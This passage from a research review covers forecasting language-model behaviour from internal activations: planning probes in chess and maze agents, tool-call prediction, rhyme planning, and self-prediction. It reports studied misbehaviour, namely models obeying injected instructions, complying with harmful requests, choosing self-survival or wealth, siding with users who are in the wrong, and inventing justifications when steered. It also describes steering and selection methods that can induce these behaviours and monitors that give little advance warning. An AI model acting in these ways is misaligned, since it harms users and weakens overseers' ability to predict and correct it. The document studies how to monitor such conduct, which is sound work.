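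The claim that Leela uses this information rests on interventions. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with the one the network computed for a slightly altered input. Jenner and colleagues did this at the landing square of the third move, in one of the later layers. On average, it cut the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. In another test, they zeroed a single number that controls how much information flows from the third move's square to the first move's square. Leela has about 1.5 million such numbers for a given board, but in more than a tenth of puzzles, zeroing this one cut the odds enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less.

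*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe's accuracy fell with distance and was quite low by the seventh move, though still better than on a random network. The mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The part of the network that mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved mattered much less in other positions. Cruz could also decode the opponent's replies from the activations, but patching didn't show that those replies had a clear direct effect on Leela's choice.

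### A plan that the network doesn't follow

A plan that a probe reads correctly can still be a poor forecast. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed activations from Leela's intermediate layers straight to the stage that selects a move, to see what the network would have played at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they called "forgotten puzzles", some intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the full network played a different move.

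Leela's look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. A probe could still decode the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles Leela solved. The network's separate estimate of the chance of winning also favoured the correct move in 97% of cases. But Leela didn't play the correct move, and usually chose a quiet move over a forcing one such as a sacrifice.

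A forecast of Leela's play based on the decoded line would be wrong from the first move, and the decoded third move would probably never be played. Forecasters should therefore check that the network's actual output matches the plan's first move before relying on the rest. This check is easy with Leela, which chooses its move in a single pass, but it is less useful for forecasting what an agent will do before it has finished deciding.

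Sandmann and colleagues think that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but overrides the winning move in the forgotten puzzles. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the failures. In a broader set of puzzles, though, the network with the same steering also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so the steering must do more than stop the late layers from overriding a winning move.

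### A language model in a maze

MuZero's plan is easy to read because its designers built in a planning component, which language models lack. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on a task closer to Sokoban than to ordinary writing. The model moved through grid mazes from 7×7 to 15×15 squares. At each step, it received the whole current maze as text, reasoned briefly, and chose to go up, down, left or right.

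The researchers trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from activations at a few tokens, either just before the reasoning or just after it. The decoder produced all ten moves at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to predict the next. If the first two moves of a route go right, the third is often easy to guess, so a decoder that predicted each move from the earlier ones might seem to find a plan that the model didn't have.

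The metric was prefix accuracy, the share of runs in which the decoder predicted all of the first N moves correctly. Guessing at random among four directions gives 0.25^N, or 25% for one move and about 0.1% for five.

For one move, the best decoder reached 66.49% accuracy with activations from after the reasoning and 41.5% with activations from before it. Accuracy dropped quickly as the number of moves increased. By five moves, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions, but the decoder was right in only 7.3% of runs. This fell to 5.0% at six moves and 3.8% at seven, or about eleven of the 300 test runs. That is still far above random guessing, but guessing that the model will keep going in the same direction would also beat random guessing.

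The 7.3% is far below the 87% for MuZero's next five actions. The two tasks differ in many ways, but much of the gap is probably because GPT-OSS-20B reasons from scratch before every move and picks its words partly at random. A complete five-move plan may therefore not exist when the decoder runs.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from encoding the maze's overall layout towards encoding the next move. They found some support for this by training another probe to reconstruct the maze from the activations. Its accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after.

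It is less clear whether the decoder beats simpler forecasts. Once GPT-OSS-20B has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so letting it run for a few more tokens would reveal the move almost every time. The 66.49% therefore measures how much a small decoder can extract at that point, not how predictable the model is.

An observer could also ignore the internals and assume that the model will take the shortest route. In the densest mazes there is only one route to the goal, and the model made the right move 66.6% of the time. In open grids it always made a move on some shortest route, though it often had two to choose from. The figures cover different sets of moves, so the comparison is rough, but a shortest-path program would probably forecast the next move about as well as the decoder did.

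Internals might be more useful for forecasting mistakes. Arghal and colleagues used the reconstructed mazes as an estimate of what the model believed about its surroundings. The reconstructions placed the model and the goal in roughly the right positions but often missed walls. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the reconstructed one, so the model may have been acting sensibly on an inaccurate representation of the maze.

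However, the reconstructed maze predicted the model's moves less well than the real one. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were on a shortest route in the reconstruction, compared with about 87% in the real maze. The reconstruction helps explain a mistake after it has happened, but to use it in advance, a forecaster would need to know when a mistake was coming.

The researchers also tried to change GPT-OSS-20B's moves by patching. They moved the model or the goal to another square, recorded the new activations, and copied them into a run on the original maze. When they patched one layer at a time, the move didn't change in any of 456 runs, even at the tokens where the decoder could read it. When they patched all the layers together, it always changed. In Sokoban, by contrast, the vectors used to read DRC's plan at one layer could also redirect the agent from that layer.

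## Reading a language model's choice before it writes

A language model may not have worked out a five-move route through a maze before it starts writing, but a single yes-or-no choice is easier to forecast. Researchers can use the activations a model computes while reading a request to forecast fairly accurately whether it will call a tool, often hundreds of words before it does. It is much less clear whether these forecasts are more accurate than those of someone who reads the request carefully.

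### How later words can show up early

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it can compute information for later tokens in advance. A mechanism called attention lets each position in the text read the activations at earlier positions. When the model makes a bad prediction late in a text, training therefore also adjusts the computations at earlier positions, which tends to teach the model to compute early what will be useful later. Sometimes the next token itself depends on a later one, as when a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before writing the noun.

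Activations can also contain information about later tokens even when the model isn't planning ahead. If a user asks about rain in Tokyo and the tool list includes a weather service, the activations will encode both facts, and anyone who decodes them can guess that the model will call the service.

Probes are often placed at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes anything. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so this is the only one in the prompt that can draw on all of it. The model hasn't written any reasoning yet, and the random draws that will pick each token haven't happened. If the same prompt leads to a tool call in six runs out of ten, the activations at this position are the same in all ten, so the best possible forecast is a 0.6 probability of a tool call in every run.

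If a probe at this position detects a decision and not just the prompt, it must be detecting the result of this network's processing, which someone with only the prompt couldn't easily reproduce. The fairest test compares the probe's predictions with those of a capable reader who has the prompt and has also seen how the agent acted on many others.

### Tool calls before the first word of reasoning

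Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks. NVIDIA's When2Call pairs each request with a list of tools, which can be empty. A tool call is the right response in about 57% of its examples. In the rest, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it can't help. The other benchmark combined two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with requests that the available tools can handle and one with requests that they can't.

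The researchers saved activations at nine points, from the last prompt position to the first token after the reasoning, and fitted a separate linear probe for each point at each sampled layer. They trained the probes to forecast what the model would do, whether or not it was the right thing to do.

Before the first reasoning token, the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. The model then typically wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning before it acted. Esakkiraja and colleagues chose the best layer from a sweep, which probably inflates the AUROCs a little.

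The AUROC drops early in the reasoning, reaching its lowest point about 5% of the way through, and climbs back to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the reasoning introduces uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that the early tokens carry little information about the choice, since several of the reasoning traces they print open by restating the request. The information at the last prompt position is still available to later tokens, and a forecaster can keep the forecast made at that position.

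The probe's prediction before the reasoning matches its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases, and the final prediction almost always matches what the model does. Two unrelated probes that each forecast a call 57% of the time would agree in 51% of cases, so 80% is far above chance. In the remaining cases, up to a fifth of the total, either the early probe was wrong about where the model was heading or the reasoning changed the outcome, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish these. The overall pattern was similar on a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, but the early and final predictions agreed less often.

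Many of these prompts make the choice obvious, so the results don't establish that the models had mostly decided before they started to reason. A model with an empty tool list, for example, has nothing to call. In the "baby Shark" case, most readers would expect the assistant to decline, and they might have guessed a probability of a tool call close to the probe's 16%. Measuring how much the probe adds to such a guess would require comparing it with a strong text-only forecaster trained on the same record of what each model did. Comparisons between layers and between points in the reasoning don't measure this.

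### What the steering test adds

Esakkiraja and colleagues also tested whether the signal at the last prompt position affects the choice. They added their steering vector to push the model towards a tool call, or subtracted it to push the model away. Each figure below is the share of 100 held-out examples in which the strongest steering reversed the model's choice.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
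|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers added a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it never changed the choice. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not only its size.

This is good evidence that the signal, or something closely aligned with it, can influence tool calls, but weaker evidence that the choice was already made at the last prompt position. The vector came from that position, but the researchers kept adding it while the model wrote, so it could have worked by biasing the reasoning. Consistent with this, the strongest steering changed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's choices when reasoning was switched off.

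After steering changed the model's choice, its reasoning often contained made-up justifications for the new one. Two other language models, acting as judges, compared the steered and unsteered responses. On When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the steered response included invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call. Steering against a call led to more hesitation. Asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched for one straight away. The steered model questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, and ended by asking for more information.

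Successful steering doesn't make the original forecast any more accurate. A signal can forecast an action without causing it, and a cause can be a poor forecaster if other causes often outweigh it. For example, a probe forecast GLM-Z1-9B's tool calls on When2Call with an AUROC above 0.90, but steering prevented only 11% of them, though stronger steering might have prevented more. When steering does work, the probe may be tracking part of the mechanism, and so might keep working when superficial features of the prompts change. That needs a separate test on new prompts.

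### Probes that forecast the right action instead of the actual one

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, compared activations with a text-only baseline for predicting which tool a request needs. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt position over a few example requests, then matched each new request to the tool with the most similar average. On the BFCL benchmark, this found the right tool for 53% to 74% of requests in three models tuned to follow instructions. A small text encoder given only the request, without the list of tools, found it for 81%.

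The right tool here is the one in the benchmark's answer key, which may not be the one the model calls. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, which has only learned to continue text, the right tool could be identified from the activations for 75% of requests, but the model wrote the right tool's name for only 3%. Someone who used the activations to predict the model's choice would therefore have been wrong for at least 72% of requests. Supplying the opening of the answer, in case the model was only struggling with the format, didn't help. The base version of Qwen3-4B, by contrast, writes tool calls fairly well.

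A similar gap exists in the decision whether to call a tool at all. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks ranging from simple sums to trillion-scale arithmetic. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one. A probe at the last prompt position predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC was still at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so the probe wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones.

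The models' behaviour didn't follow the label. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, although models can mostly solve such tasks without tools. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool but fail to act on this. A forecaster who used the probe to predict tool calls would have predicted far too few.

Sun and colleagues' probe predicts whether the model needs a tool, while Esakkiraja and colleagues' predicts whether it calls one. The two probes have similar AUROCs at the same position, and on prompts where need and action coincide, an experimenter could easily mistake one for the other. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) fits separate probes for need and action. On arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, its action probes reached a Matthews correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of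 at least 0.4 across many layers and positions in nearly every model. If calls and non-calls were equally common and the errors balanced, 0.4 would mean 70% accuracy.

The most informative prompts for a forecaster are those on which the model does something a sensible reader wouldn't expect. Matched prompts help too. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reduces long agent prompts to pairs that differ in one verb. The model calls a tool when the verb is "write" and answers directly when it is "discuss". A probe that separates such pairs can't be relying on the topic or the tool list, which are the same in both prompts. It could still be relying on the verb, and anyone who has noticed the verb's effect can predict the model's choice from the prompt alone.

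Forecasting the model's mistakes is a harder test, since knowing the right answer isn't enough. Wu and colleagues found that a tool call was more likely to be wrong when the activations were about equally close to two tools' averages. Across four models, the gap between the two distances predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78. The model's confidence in the first token of the tool's name did worse on three of the four models. Scoring the full name of every candidate tool did about as well as the gap, but took much longer. The evidence is thin, with only 13 to 61 errors per model. Someone reading the requests might also flag many of the same ones, because a request that leaves the model between two tools is often ambiguous to people too.

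Wu and colleagues also tried to rule out topic as the explanation by using airline-booking conversations, in which every tool concerns the same subject. A linear probe predicted the model's next tool call better than probes fitted to shuffled labels or noise. This makes it unlikely that the probe was only detecting a broad topic or fitting noise, but the control doesn't show how well someone could predict the call by reading the conversation.

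### A rhyme at the end of the next line

Tool calls usually come with strong hints in the prompt. Poetry gives a model more freedom, because many words could end a line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. They asked whether a probe at the line break could predict the last word of the next line, about eight tokens later.

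They first checked whether probes can do this on ordinary text. They collected passages from a large general corpus, let the models continue them, and trained probes to predict the token that the model would write a given number of positions ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. Language models evidently don't encode everything they are about to write in a form that probes can read.

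In couplets, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word far better than the eight-token probes did on ordinary text. In large models, they also did much better than probes slightly further into the second line. In the Gemma 3 family, their advantage over probes at the first written token grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. Among the Qwen and Llama models, only the largest in each family showed a clear advantage.

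Ma and Rui point out that what looks like planning may only be the line break picking up the word "fright" through attention. A probe that recovers "fright" can guess "night" or "light" from the rhyme alone. One of their measures counts any rhyming word as correct. The missing baseline is a forecaster that sees only the last word of the first line and has learned which rhymes each model favours.

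Ma and Rui also ran patching experiments to test whether the models use what the probe finds. While a model was continuing one poem, they replaced an activation with one from a poem that called for a different rhyme. In one case, they replaced the activation at "fright" with one from a line ending in "fear", and the model finished the couplet with "appear".

They then made similar replacements at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation at the best single layer moved 63% of completions to the new rhyme (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The influence of the rhyme word fell sharply around the same depth in the network, which suggests that the line break had become the main influence on the rhyme. Five attention heads, the components that copy information between positions, could account for about 90% of this effect.

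In the other 13 models, replacing the line-break activations had little or no effect. When Ma and Rui replaced Llama-3.1-70B's line-break activations at every layer at once, only 2% of completions changed to the new rhyme. The same replacement at the rhyme word changed 75%. The coming rhyme could be read from Llama's activations at the line break, but the model still relied on the word "fright" to produce it.

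A copy that the model doesn't use can be as good for forecasting as the original. A probe at Llama's line break works because the copy there and the final rhyme both depend on "fright". It fails when either one stops depending on that word. For example, if someone overwrote the line-break activation with one from a "fear" poem, the probe would presumably forecast a word like "appear", and Llama would still write "night". Ordinary prompts don't cause this mismatch.

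These results all come from one kind of verse, and each patching figure rests on only five pairs of poems. Gemma-3-27B is the best case here for a decision that a probe could read before the model writes, because the information is present at the line break and the model uses it. However, the model may be using only the rhyme sound, with the exact word still undecided. Patching changed the sound the line ended in, but this doesn't show that the model had already chosen between rhyming words such as "night" and "light".

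### The average answer and its spread

The probes described so far each forecast one chosen feature of the output. He and Jiralerspong instead forecast the model's average activation, at one layer, over its whole answer. Since the same prompt can lead to many answers, they forecast both the mean of this activation across those answers and how much it varies between them.

They collected 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and had Qwen3.5-9B answer each one four times. Their forecasters saw only the activations from the model's reading of the prompt. They scored forecasts of the average with

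R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of always forecasting the overall mean)

so that 0 means no better than giving every prompt the same forecast and 1 means perfect. On new prompts from the same source, a linear forecaster scored 0.78 and a small neural network 0.87.

He and Jiralerspong then tested the same forecasters, without refitting them, on two sets of quite different prompts. WeirdChat collects prompts that provoke unexpected behaviour, and IFEval tests whether models follow precise instructions. The neural network's score fell to 0.73 on WeirdChat and 0.68 on IFEval, and the linear forecaster's fell to 0.61 and 0.50.

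Forecasting the spread of the answers was harder. One forecaster assumed the answers follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the predicted average. It ranked familiar prompts well by how much their answers would vary, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 is a perfect ranking), but the correlation fell to 0.61 on WeirdChat. It also overestimated the variation, by about 50% on familiar prompts and nearly 100% on WeirdChat. For another model, Gemma 4, the same method could hardly rank the prompts at all, although it forecast the average accurately.

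A high R² is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a model's decisions. The forecaster can explain much of the difference between prompts from the topic alone, since answers to cooking questions are about cooking. An answer that complies with a request and one that refuses it may have quite similar average activations, even though that difference matters far more to an operator than the topic does.

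He and Jiralerspong therefore checked whether their forecasts could predict behaviours such as deception or encouraging self-harm. They trained probes to recognise each group of behaviours in the activations of finished answers, then applied those probes to the forecast activations. In all four groups they tested, the neural network's forecasts predicted behaviour on held-out WeirdChat prompts better than a probe on the prompt's activations did, though sometimes only slightly. Forecasting the answer first probably helps because the forecaster learned from half a million prompts without behaviour labels, whereas WeirdChat supplied only about 1,600 labelled prompts for training.

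The test that bears most directly on reading the prompt replaced the agent's own activations with another model's. With 100,000 training prompts, the neural network forecast Qwen3.5-9B's average answer with an R² of 0.86 from that model's own activations, and 0.81 from those of Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model given the same prompts. For Gemma 4, the figures were 0.85 and 0.82. Using the agent's own activations removed about a quarter of the remaining error for Qwen3.5 and 15% for Gemma. A stronger outside model might reduce that advantage.

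Researchers could apply the same swap to tool calls. They would take prompts on which two models behave differently and forecast one model's calls, first from its own activations and then from the other model's. If its own activations gave much better forecasts, the probe would be using information about that model and not only about the prompt.

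## Forecasting how a model's reasoning will turn out

When the same prompt can lead to different actions, a probe on the prompt can only give each action's probability, which is the same for every run. As the model writes its reasoning, these probabilities move towards 0 or 1, and a forecaster who follows the reasoning can update the forecast. How well this works, and whether it requires activations or only the text, depends partly on how researchers measure the probabilities.

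### Labelling each sentence by resampling

Researchers estimate the probability of an outcome by resampling, and can repeat the estimate at many points in a text. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this token by token along a fixed response. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that the mix of outcomes typically stays flat or drifts slowly for long stretches, then changes sharply, sometimes after one token.

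Kortukov and colleagues applied the idea to behaviour, cutting the text at sentence boundaries. They studied six behaviours in four open reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the behaviours involved multiple-choice questions that offered the model a smaller but immediate reward, its own survival, or money. The other three involved free-form answers, in which the model could comply with a harmful request, obey an instruction that someone had slipped into its input, or side with a user who most readers of the story thought was in the wrong.

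The labelling had four steps:

1. Sample ten complete responses to each prompt.
2. Split each response, including the reasoning, into sentences.
3. Cut the response after each sentence in turn, and have the model finish it ten times from the cut (thirty times for the DeepSeek model).
4. Label the cut with the share of endings that show the behaviour.

Ten 50-sentence responses to one prompt require 5,000 extra endings. Labelling one behaviour for one model took 4 to 40 hours on up to four data-centre GPUs. That is fast enough for collecting training data, but too slow to warn an operator during a run.

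The ten complete responses disagreed on 23% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. These figures probably understate how often more than one outcome is possible, because a model that complies with a request 95% of the time will still give ten matching responses about 60% of the time. Kortukov and colleagues take unanimous prompts as cases where the model had effectively decided before it started to reason. That may be right for many of them, but the responses would also agree if the model's reasoning reliably led it to the same conclusion.

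The probabilities along a run are tied together by simple arithmetic. Averaged over all the sentences the model might write next, the probability after the next sentence equals the probability now:

p(now) = Σ P(next sentence is s) × p(after s)

If some possible sentences make compliance more likely, others must make it less likely. In one example, the DeepSeek model responded twice to the same harmful request, and few readers would have guessed that the responses' openings mattered. The model went on to comply in 70% of endings after a first sentence starting "Okay, so I need to", but in 40% after one starting "Alright, so I need to".

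The true gap may be smaller than 30 points, because the estimate has a standard error of about 12 points with thirty endings per cut, and this was presumably one of the more striking examples. *Forking Fast* notes more generally that with only about twenty samples, it is hard to tell a real turning point from noise by eye.

Noisy labels are less of a problem for training a forecaster, because the errors tend to average out over many examples. When He and Jiralerspong trained forecasters to predict a model's average answer, eight runs per prompt gave most of the benefit of sixteen, and adding new prompts helped more than adding runs.

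### How accurate the probes are

Kortukov and colleagues trained a linear probe to estimate these probabilities from a middle layer's activations at the end of each sentence. The probe's forecast fell on the same side of 50% as the label in 64% to 91% of cases. This rate exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, and the probe did best on compliance with harmful requests. The mean absolute error was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice questions and typically 0.1 to 0.2 on the other three behaviours. A small neural network did only slightly better.

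Some of this error comes from the labels. When the true probability of an outcome is 0.5, the share of ten endings with that outcome differs from it by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to be off by that much. This noise shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1, but the best probes may still be closer to perfect forecasts than their errors suggest.

The probes had smaller errors than random guesses or a constant forecast of the average, but those baselines are easy to beat. For a rare behaviour, always forecasting zero has a smaller error on this measure than always forecasting the average. Some of the accuracy scores are also less impressive than they look. GPT-OSS-20B chose the wealth-seeking option in only 7.7% of ordinary runs, so always forecasting the other option would be right about 92% of the time.

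The test also pooled sentences from 100 prompts, so a probe could do well just by recognising which prompts usually lead to compliance, as with the two programming tasks of unequal difficulty. Since there was no text-only baseline, the probe might be detecting arguments in the reasoning that any attentive reader would notice.

### Detecting a behaviour and forecasting it

The usual way to find a behaviour in a model's activations is to compare activations from finished responses with and without the behaviour. Kortukov and colleagues argue that this finds "detection features", which respond to behaviour already in the text. They distinguish these from "prediction features", which carry information about behaviour that hasn't appeared yet.

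The researchers trained two probes of the same kind, one on activations from every sentence of the response and one on activations from the final answer only. For all six behaviours, the answer-only probe was clearly worse at forecasting from early and middle reasoning. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer, where the behaviour was already visible.

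This makes sense because a probe trained on final answers can succeed by recognising a refusal or a verdict, and early reasoning contains neither. A monitor that reliably recognises misbehaviour in finished text may therefore give almost no advance notice of it, so a warning system should be trained on activations from before the act.

It's less clear that the model has two separate sets of features. Early reasoning differs from final answers in many other ways, and probes often do badly on text unlike their training data even when the information they need is present. Kortukov and colleagues also describe prediction features as capturing the model's intentions. The results don't establish this, since a probe that only tracked which outcome the reasoning so far favoured would also forecast the outcome.

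### Choosing sentences by their forecast

Kortukov and colleagues' selection method uses the forecasts to choose each sentence from several candidates, which controls the output without changing activations. In their tests, the model drafted ten candidates at each step and a small neural network scored them. The program kept the highest-scoring candidate to encourage the behaviour, or the lowest-scoring one to prevent it.

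The effect was often large. The DeepSeek model sided with users who were in the wrong in 69.7% of ordinary runs. Selecting against this behavior cut the rate to 13.8%, and selecting for it raised the rate to 93.9%. The effect was much smaller in other cases. GPT-OSS-20B's wealth-seeking rate fell from 7.7% to 6.3% with selection against it and rose to 25.3% with selection for it. Even choosing between two candidates at each step could make a substantial difference.

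These results are also better evidence about the forecasts than the accuracy scores are. All ten candidates follow the same prompt and the same reasoning so far, so recognising the prompt can't help rank them. If the ranking were random, keeping the top candidate would leave the rate unchanged. The network must therefore detect something about how this run will turn out, although a classifier that read only the candidate sentences might also do this.

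Kortukov and colleagues compared selection with ordinary steering, which adds a vector to the activations. With the DeepSeek model, steering made the text less natural in 9 of 12 tests, as measured by perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text), while selection did so in one. With GPT-OSS-20B, steering ruined nearly all responses in three of the six tests but had a stronger effect than selection in the other three. Selection usually did little damage, but when the researchers selected for wealth-seeking in GPT-OSS-20B, 18% of the responses had no usable answer.

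Selection causes less damage because the model drafted every sentence. But after fifty such choices, the response may be one the model would almost never have written on its own. Selection probably also makes the network's estimates less reliable, because a candidate can be chosen as a result of the network overestimating its probability.

### Forecasters that read the written reasoning

Levy and colleagues tested how much someone can learn from a run's text without its activations. Their forecaster reads one finished run and forecasts what the model would do on other runs, so it can't warn anyone about the run it has just read. It estimates two quantities.

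Rerun consistency is the chance that another run would give the same answer. If c of n runs gave the observed answer, including the observed run itself, the label is

(c − 1) / (n − 1)

With 8 matching runs out of 10, this comes to 7/9, or about 0.78.

Counterfactual sensitivity measures how much the answer depends on one part of the prompt, such as a piece of evidence. If f is the share of runs that give the answer on the full prompt, and g is the share after someone deletes that part, the label is

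(f − g) / f

with negative values set to 0. If deleting a clue cuts the share from 10 in 10 to 4 in 10, the sensitivity is 0.6. Levy and colleagues used only prompts on which at least 70% of the runs agreed, so that a change in the answer would usually reflect the deletion and not chance.

The researchers give their copy of the target model a new output stage that produces a number, then train all of the copy's weights on labelled runs. An unchanged copy could recompute the original run's activations from the text, but training changes the weights, so the forecaster's activations differ from the original's. To forecast sensitivity, the researchers repeat the prompt after the answer so that the forecaster can use the reasoning when it evaluates each clue.

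The target models were OLMo-3-7B-Think and the smaller Qwen3.5-2B. Both checked factual claims against Wikipedia evidence and solved logic puzzles, and OLMo also did maths word problems. For comparison, two much larger models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, read the same runs and made the same forecasts without training on the target. The table gives rank correlations between forecasts and labels.

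| Forecaster | OLMo, sensitivity | OLMo, consistency | Qwen, sensitivity | Qwen, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained copy | 0.731 | 0.571 | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 | 0.522 | 0.267 |

The trained copy did better in every comparison, using less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated compute. Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information about future behaviour that an ordinary reading does not reveal.

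This may be true, but the copy also had an advantage unrelated to reading the reasoning. It had trained on thousands of examples of the target's behaviour, while the larger models were given none. A version of the forecaster that received only the prompt, with no reasoning or answer, still reached 0.348 on OLMo's consistency, slightly better than either large model did with the whole run. A fairer test would give the large models a similar record of OLMo's past behaviour.

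Scores also differed widely between tasks. On OLMo's logic puzzles, the copy's correlation for consistency was 0.627, against 0.245 for GPT-5.4 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the factual claims, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly ahead, with 0.607 to the copy's 0.580. No forecaster did well on the maths problems, where the copy scored only 0.140. In a further test, the forecasters estimated whether OLMo's answer depended on a hint from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.768, better than a copy trained directly on this task (0.732) but worse than one that had first learned to forecast sensitivity (0.800).

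Levy and colleagues then removed parts of the forecaster's input to see what it relied on. Without the reasoning, its consistency score fell from 0.568 to 0.316. They write that this substantially hurt both forecasts, but the sensitivity score fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. How much an answer depends on a clue may be fairly clear from the problem and the answer, while whether the model would reach the same answer again seems to depend more on how the reasoning went.

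The prompt alone gave 0.567 for sensitivity, but this version had no second copy of the prompt, so it had to judge each clue without the text that came after it. Adding the reasoning and answer, still without the second copy, gave almost the same score, 0.578. Most of the apparent gain over the prompt-only version could therefore come from having the whole problem available when judging each clue.

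Training the whole copy also mattered. Training only the new output stage, with OLMo's weights frozen, gave scores of 0.245 for sensitivity and 0.475 for consistency. Starting from random weights gave 0.534 and 0.477. The forecaster benefits from starting with a trained language model, but the experiment doesn't show that this model has to be the target. Starting from another model of similar size would test that.

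### Asking the model to forecast itself

A model can have the weights that determine its behavior and still forecast that behavior poorly when asked. Levy and colleagues gave OLMo one of its own runs and asked how often it would repeat the answer. Its forecasts had a correlation of −0.025 with the labels when it was asked in a fresh conversation, and 0.159 when it was asked as a follow-up in the same conversation. A trained copy of OLMo reached 0.571.

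Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that training can help models predict their own answers. They asked each model about simple properties of the answers it would give, without letting it write out any reasoning. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Before training, models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common reply. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt.

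They also trained other models to make the same forecasts from the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B forecast its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, forecast Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o forecast its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama forecast GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

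In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on another model's answers. They didn't retrain its forecasts of its own behaviour, but they partly followed the change. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, the forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A memorised description of its earlier behaviour wouldn't have produced this shift.

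The most natural explanation is that before it replies, the model internally computes the answer it would give and then extracts the property from it. This would also explain why models couldn't forecast the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of a response, any better than always guessing the most common result would. A review takes hundreds of tokens, and a model can't produce all of them internally before its first word. The same limit should apply to any decision that depends on a long reasoning trace. Models also had no advantage over other models in forecasting whether they would give in to pressure from a user. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

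Several later papers dispute how much of this is self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data might each forecast itself better than it forecasts the other simply because they differ. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that, in that paper's tests, similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for privileged self-access mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are at modelling them, but does not treat this as showing explicit awareness of their own processing.

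A model's self-report helps a forecaster only if it adds to what an outsider could learn from the input, regardless of whether the model introspects or simulates itself answering. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) checked this for experiments in which models seemed to report on their own activations. The models read short descriptions of actions and predicted labels that researchers had computed from the activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the network's initial encoding of the words did as well or better. When the labels were instead computed to be unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Singh and colleagues don't dismiss Binder and colleagues' result, which they regard as consistent with a model simulating itself.

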